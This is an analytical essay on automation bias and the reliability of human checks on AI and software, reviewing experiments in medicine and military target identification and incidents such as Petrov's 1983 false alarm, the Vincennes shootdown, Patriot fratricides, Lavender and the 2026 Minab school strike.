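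Rare errors are also hard to spot when someone does look for them. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, probably because they give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper on industrial plants, that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Much of the work of supervising a reliable machine is this kind of watching.

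Experiments seldom reproduce the low rate of positive cases that people see in ordinary work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, to examine how a high rate of cancer affects their reading. Expecting cancer in half the mammograms makes the task different from ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and a radiologist may expect to find nothing all morning.

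### Time pressure and workload

When time is short, five minutes spent checking one alert are five minutes taken from the others. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an example in which people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. The same reviewers would then have about 180 times as many targets to examine. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, is mainly worried that armed forces will attack more lawful targets because they can find more, but the example also shows why reviewers may be unable to keep up checks designed for the slower pace.

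One experiment suggests that time pressure affects the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they accepted advice that moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and made a correct judgement wrong in 38, or about 7% of all the assessments. That rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the estimates that the advice made wrong were further from the truth under time pressure.

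The 7% is lower than the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with them. Many reported rates of automation bias have this problem. Two studies can report rates that differ several-fold just because one counts every case and the other only those in which the advice was wrong.

### Skill that fades without use

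Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job while taking away their practice at it. Designers automate what they can and keep an operator to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, since something unusual has happened, but the operator has fewer chances to practise. She may also have lost track of what the plant was doing, because she was not controlling it. By this argument, a seismologist who judges only the events that software lists could become worse at finding faint ones in the raw recordings.

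Some evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost some skill, or may have become used to waiting for the software to highlight things. But the study did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or a heavier workload could also explain part of the fall.

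Soldiers might lose moral skills as well as visual ones. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling". If deciding whether to shoot is a skill that requires practice, soldiers who regularly leave the decision to software may become worse at making it themselves. This is plausible, but testing it would take years of observation, and each experiment on soldiers so far has lasted minutes.

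### Relying on someone else's check

Adding a second reviewer can make a check worse if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors and misses 10%. If a second reviewer joins and both check less carefully, each might catch only 60%. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. Two reviewers do better than the one careful reviewer only if each catches more than about 68%.

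Targeting gives people many opportunities to rely on someone else's check. An image analyst with doubts about a launcher may pass it on because staff will validate the target later, and the staff may assume that the analyst would have rejected anything doubtful. People can rely on software in the same way. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person feels less responsible for a decision because some of the responsibility seems to lie with the machine or the chain of command that approved its use.

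### The founding experiment

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the first controlled experiment to separate errors of omission from errors of commission. In the experiment, reported in their 1999 paper *Does automation bias decision-making?*, volunteers monitored gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always right, and everyone could see them.

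On the monitoring task, the volunteers without the computer did better. Those who had it missed events that the gauges showed but the computer did not report. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both the gauges and their training. Checking took only a glance, so effort alone does not explain these errors very well. The volunteers seem to have treated the computer's reports as a substitute for watching the gauges.

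Skitka and her colleagues later repeated the experiment with crews of two. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directions. A second person watching the same computer apparently adds little, at least when the two don't have separate jobs.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Medicine is the best-measured parallel to scientific and military work, because researchers can usually establish what a scan shows and then count the mistakes people make in reading it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review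 of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller and newer experiment. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries), with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI finding |
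|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected the brain-scan readers completely but the mammogram readers only partly. This may be because the aneurysm software marked a particular place on the scan, which an expert could inspect in seconds, while a suggested rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing specific to check. The difference could also be chance, since each brain-scan percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

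The mammogram figures compare radiologists' scores after wrong suggestions with their scores after correct ones. The correct suggestions may have raised scores above what the radiologists would have managed alone, so the gap may overstate the harm done by the wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to be right, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

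Inaccurate advice from people may cause similar harm, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate, whichever label it carried. Some of what researchers call automation bias is probably a general willingness to follow advice, so an organisation that replaced its software with a junior analyst would still have some of the same trouble.

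Omissions have received less attention. The same paper cites a finding that incorrect prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without it. A more recent experiment tested selective prediction, in which a system withholds its output when uncertainty is high. It randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only those that were not withheld. The paper's title gives the main finding: *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025). Clinicians can't follow a wrong prediction that they never see, but some may take a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is well.

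Training appears to reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model, some of which were wrong. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced trainees were about a tenth of those among the less advanced. The study had only 20 trainees and used no actual images, so the true effect could be much smaller.

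Results also depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where workers have a reason to finish quickly and no stake in questions such as whether a criminal will reoffend. Experts doing tasks close to their real jobs showed much weaker bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were experts doing a familiar task, so a lack of incentive cannot explain all of the bias.

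### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and gave an answer. In some rounds they received no recommendation. In the others they received one and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right.

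Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored each participant on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. This pattern fits the idea that people who know a little about a technology are impressed by it but don't yet see its limits.

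This curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how biased they were, because someone who corrects a mistake after good advice also changes their answer. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. If relying on software makes people less skilled, they may come to rely on it more.

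Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by looking carefully.

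| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Classed as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which nobody could have followed wrong advice because the advice was right. The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and background in and attitudes to AI. This row is the better guide to what happens when the software makes a mistake. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, so the difference is probably real.

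The true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower than 45%, because that figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. About 44% of the cadets' 2,360 rounds had AI advice, and half of the rounds were easy, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 counted. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer may therefore appear in the table as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

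It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

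The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while the civilians in the comparison made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference to the cadets. This suggests that the cadets were paying attention to what an interpreter should, since an adviser's record matters more than whether it is a person or an AI.

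### Approving strikes and deciding to shoot

The largest study of military personnel suggests that they distrust targeting software. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

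The personnel became less averse to the software when it gave more explanation. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two groups. He says the study found no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars often assume such bias in targeting without testing for it. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison shows that participants trusted the software less than they trusted officers, but not whether they trusted either the right amount. To use invented numbers, suppose they approved 90% of strikes recommended by officers and 80% of identical strikes recommended by software, when only 60% deserved approval. A study could then find algorithm aversion among people who still check too little and approve far too many of the software's recommendations.

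In an experiment closer to combat, Dobos and colleagues showed each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long. The trainees controlled a simulated gun with a mouse and had to decide whether to shoot a person approaching a friendly soldier. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from real object-recognition software, and these labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

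The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on their own eyes, which would make sense if looking at the person was as easy as reading the label. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

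The trainees' own judgement was not very reliable. In one set of clips, the approaching person carried either a rifle or a camera. On the usual reading of such a model, the published estimates imply that trainees who saw the clearer footage made the correct decision about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually chose to shoot the person holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented some of those errors, so ignoring the software was not obviously the safer choice. Had the labels worked as their supporters hope, one would expect to see the benefit in these clips.

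### Why over-trust can still occur in the field

Most of the reasons people stop checking take time to develop, and the military experiments were short, so their results don't necessarily contradict accounts of operators who approve whatever the software proposes. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey. None was at the end of a night shift or had a quota of targets to approve, and all knew that researchers would examine their answers.

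The software in the aircraft test was also unusually bad. Because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, about half were wrong. A cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft alone would have done better ignoring the software than following it every time. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and they did much worse when the suggestions were wrong. The tasks and participants differed in many other ways, but one would expect this contrast if a run of correct outputs makes people less careful.

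Researchers use high error rates because they can then observe enough errors in less time. To observe 100 wrong outputs from a system that is wrong 1% of the time, people would have to examine 10,000 outputs. At 45 seconds each, that would take 125 hours, compared with about 47 hours for all 236 cadets together. If half of the outputs are wrong, 200 outputs are enough, and examining them takes two and a half hours. The easiest experiments to run are therefore the least like working with a reliable system, where the cost-of-checking formula predicts the least checking.

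The aircraft test could not detect errors of omission either. As Kahn and colleagues point out, participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers, so the test could not show whether people habitually wait for the software to prompt them. The Israeli participants judged strikes that a person or system had already proposed. In an operations room, an analyst may stop looking at the unflagged parts of a video after weeks in which the software has found everything of interest. She could then miss a vehicle that the software did not mark, even if she is sceptical of every alert.

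Laboratory conditions can also exaggerate over-trust, as they probably did for the Mechanical Turk workers, who had nothing at stake. Soldiers deciding whether to kill someone have much stronger reasons to be careful, which may be why the Israeli personnel were most wary of the software when many civilians were at risk. The radiologists' figures are not a reliable estimate for targeting staff, and we can't assume the cadets' 8.3% would hold after six months of operations.

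Some apparent over-trust may come from orders rather than psychology. Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets proposed by a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that operators used the program according to how much confidence their commanders required under the rules of engagement. They add that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote those procedures are at fault. An operator who approves a target in seconds because the rules allow it when the score is high enough may have no personal bias towards machines. An experiment that tests operators one at a time, without those rules, would miss the problem.

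## Military cases in which a person caught or missed an error

Investigators or journalists have worked out what the system displayed, what its users knew and how long they had in several incidents in which people died. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, know that nobody will die if they accept bad advice. These incidents are more useful for finding out why human checks fail than how often, because a false alert that an operator deletes in time seldom becomes public. The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* misread correct data. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews trusted data that was wrong, and at Minab in 2026, US forces bombed a school that their main database still listed as a military site.

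### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where computers processed data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines. The computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more, and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had to tell his superiors quickly whether to believe the warning. After about five minutes, he told them it was a false alarm.

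Petrov explained his reasons in interviews with the *Washington Post* in 1999 and later with other journalists. He had learned in training that an American attack would begin with a huge number of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he thought the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. Colleagues who watched the satellites' pictures could not see a missile. Ground radar had detected nothing either, but this was weak evidence because real missiles would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Petrov said he had put the chance of a real attack at about 50-50 and had acted partly on a feeling.

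The number of missiles was probably his best evidence. Suppose that one real attack in a thousand would begin with only about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show about that many. Someone who thought an attack and a fault equally likely before counting the missiles should put the chance of an attack at about 0.2% after counting them. The computers could not make this correction because nobody had programmed them to account for how a nuclear war would start.

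The same argument would have misled Petrov if the faulty system had reported hundreds of missiles. A false alarm on that scale had occurred in the United States on 9 November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the warning computers and the screens displayed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. Their check was more dependable than Petrov's because they didn't have to guess how an enemy would behave.

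Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the Soviet alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would have had radar data before any missiles landed, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. He did spare them from having to decide how to respond before that data arrived, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, while he was the only officer on the team with a civilian education. If another officer would have passed the warning on, the error was caught because Petrov happened to be on shift.

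### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

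Later accounts often blame the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), for example, describes Aegis as marking the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14 fighter, and the crew as trusting the computer over the hard data. The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found something close to the reverse. Aegis did not work out what type of aircraft it was tracking. Members of the crew called it an F-14, and the data that Aegis recorded pointed to an airliner:

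| | What crew members reported | What the ship's recordings contained |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s | Only a civilian code |
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing all the way from take-off |
| Speed | Increasing as it approached | About 380 knots, normal for an airliner at that stage |

Investigators could explain the military code, which was real but came from a different aircraft. To question an aircraft's transponder (the device that broadcasts its identity), an operator had to place a marker on the screen and move it by hand as the aircraft flew. The operator probably left the marker over Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds, during which the equipment picked up a military aircraft at the airport.

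The recordings did not explain why several people thought the airliner was descending. Fogarty suggested that, after the first report of an F-14, people under stress unconsciously distorted later information to fit it. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway examined another possibility. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system dropped the one that the *Vincennes* had used, then reassigned it to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have read out accurate figures, but for that aircraft rather than the airliner.

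The display made either mistake easier to commit. Aegis showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so a sailor had to remember earlier readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, reviewed the findings and recommended a better display of altitude. Showing the word "climbing" beside the track might have helped more than having another person check it.

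The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him. The frigate *Sides* was nearby and received much of the same data, but was not in a gun battle. Its captain, David Carlson, had already decided that the aircraft was no threat.

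Most of the people involved in the Aegis case misread the data, or heard someone else's misreading and did not look for themselves. Rogers had to approve the launch, and none of the reports that reached him from his crew in the final minutes gave the correct height. The study of automation bias by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treats the case as harm from a bias against automation. That is reasonable given how much manual control the crew kept, but most of the people involved do not seem to have distrusted the data.

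### Patriot missiles in 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days after the invasion of Iraq began, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet seemed to be heading for the battery's own radar.

The British Board of Inquiry reported in 2004 that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They sent a signal that should have made the jet identify itself as friendly, but its identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the soldiers had only a limited view of the aircraft in the area. Their training had focused more on recognising general types of threat than on the threats Iraq posed or on spotting false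 alarms. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover many kinds made around the world, and a jet coming in to land could match it.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado's crew. Investigators thought the aircraft's flight path would soon have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But if a real missile had been coming, waiting would have put the soldiers' lives at risk, and their doctrine was to engage early and trust the system.

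On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had apparently given what amounted to final approval without meaning to.

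The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in a month. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed two friendly aircraft. That was roughly one fatal mistake per 20,000 flights, but 18% of the 11 engagements. As in the earlier search of a million images, even a rare error can account for a large share of the alerts when real targets are also rare.

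The crews' check was of little use because they did not know that Iraqi aircraft, the most likely source of an anti-radiation missile, were not flying, so almost any jet overhead was friendly. That knowledge would have given them good reason to doubt the software's classification of the Tornado. With only the screen to go on, they would have needed unusual confidence to hold fire for a minute.

### The dispute over Lavender

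The dispute over Lavender, a program that Israeli forces used in Gaza, is partly about whether people checked its output at all. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the program had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army allowed wide use of its lists after a manual check of several hundred cases found it to be right about 90% of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure that the person was a man.

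If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would not have removed any of the men marked by mistake. More time might not have helped either, unless the officer used it to examine why the software had given the person a high rating.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer could finish a required examination in 20 seconds. The public has no records of how long the reviews took or what material the reviewers opened.

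Later reporting put more of the blame on the level of confidence that commanders accepted, which is the explanation Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin favour. Lowering the required score makes a list longer and usually less accurate. In an invented example, 1,000 people score above 90 and 95% of them are militants, while another 2,000 score between 70 and 90 and 70% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 triples the length of the list but raises the number of people wrongly on it from 50 to 650. One of Abraham's own sources said that the number of people marked depended on the threshold the army set.

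If this explanation is right, requiring officers to spend longer on each name would change little, because the choice of threshold let the errors through. The evidence does not show which explanation is closer to the truth. Both could apply if a low threshold produced more names than anyone could examine properly.

### The school at Minab

Two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. It was a Saturday, and children were in class. Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

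Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final count of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp (2026), *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. That count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Iranian state media gave a higher toll, at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News.

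The school operated openly on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as one site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3 CNN's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's report.

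In 2019, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Planners drew up targets from the main database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility, so they would not have seen the analyst's correction from about seven years earlier. Another analyst reviewing the main database would probably not have caught the error, because the site's record looked no different from that of a real base.

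Targeting officials also seem to have relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by The Free Press Journal. Yet commercial images from 2018 already showed the playground. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the people who looked at it may not have recognised what they saw.

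CNN's sources said that the targeting system flagged records that nobody had verified for years, and that a senior officer had to approve a flagged record before the site could join the target list. The human in the loop therefore had a specific reason to check the record. The three sources said that senior commanders approved some of the flagged records anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school.

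The commanders were in a hurry because the administration wanted an overwhelming first assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts had been rushing to update records on thousands of possible targets, starting with mobile ones and those most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Aydogan (2026) relays in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that they left fixed sites, including the one at Minab, largely unverified. Information on many targets was more than ten years old, and one source told CNN it was "obviously old info."

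Starting with the missile sites was a sensible way to protect US forces, but it left the oldest records until last, even though age was the main reason to doubt a record. If one military site in a thousand changes to civilian use each year, about ten in every 1,000 ten-year-old records will be wrong. An officer cannot tell which ten from a warning that a record is old. If hundreds of records carry the same warning, approving them one by one is a formality unless someone looks at a recent image of each place.

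A force with enough staff could probably have done much of that work in time, as the earlier estimate for the Iran campaign suggests. Even a picture from 2018 contained strong signs of a school, though an image will not always show who uses a building.

Time pressure is also a weaker excuse here than it was for Captain Rogers or the Patriot crews, because the United States chose when the war would begin. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance differs from responding to an attack, especially in an operation that a country launches by choice.

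The misclassified site was entered into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, along with other possible targets, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes with Maven. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not know why, and considered this over-reliance on AI.

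A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated Maven had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir's reply is compatible with the officials' account, because Maven could have done everything the contract required while some of its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, so the check that staff had expected was at least technically possible.

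This is harder to reconcile with CNN's report of explicit warnings. If the software flagged old records, staff had some reason to expect such flags. The warnings may have appeared in one program when commanders added sites to the list, while people working later in Maven saw none. A later reviewer might then have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, when a senior officer had already dismissed the warning. Neither news organisation's account establishes whether this happened.

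Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have asked what the building was. Their work includes mapping civilian life around a target and finding less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and the one at Central Command went from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the war. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that planners had chosen not to involve the group. It is unclear whether the specialists would have caught the mistake, particularly if they had used the same database.

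Several people could therefore have stopped the strike, but investigators found that those involved had remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility. The database entry, Maven's recommendation and a senior officer's approval may have looked to each of them like good support for this, but the recommendation and probably the approval depended on the entry, so they added almost no evidence that it was correct.

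Officials have disagreed about how much to blame the technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told the *New York Times* in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was instead "human error in wartime". The mistake began with a record that people had failed to update, and an armed force could have made the same mistake with paper files. Software probably made it harder to catch by moving the record through the process in minutes and giving some staff the impression that something else was checking it.

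This account could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings. Its report was still unpublished in September 2026, although officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru still listed the causes as undisclosed in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

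The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. However, NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the US responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

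The officials who spoke to journalists may have wanted to shift blame towards commanders, the staff cuts or a contractor. Bloomberg and CNN both report the old record and the note that never reached the main database, which makes those details more credible. But the two organisations may have interviewed some of the same people, so their reports are not necessarily fully independent.

### Airwars and the strikes in Somalia

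One mistaken strike cannot show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, tried to find out by looking at US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians. The analysis also appeared as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives its main figures:

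| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. Before Maven, Airwars recorded about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths would be expected from the increase in strikes alone. The other 19 come from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. A few unusually deadly strikes could produce a rise that large.

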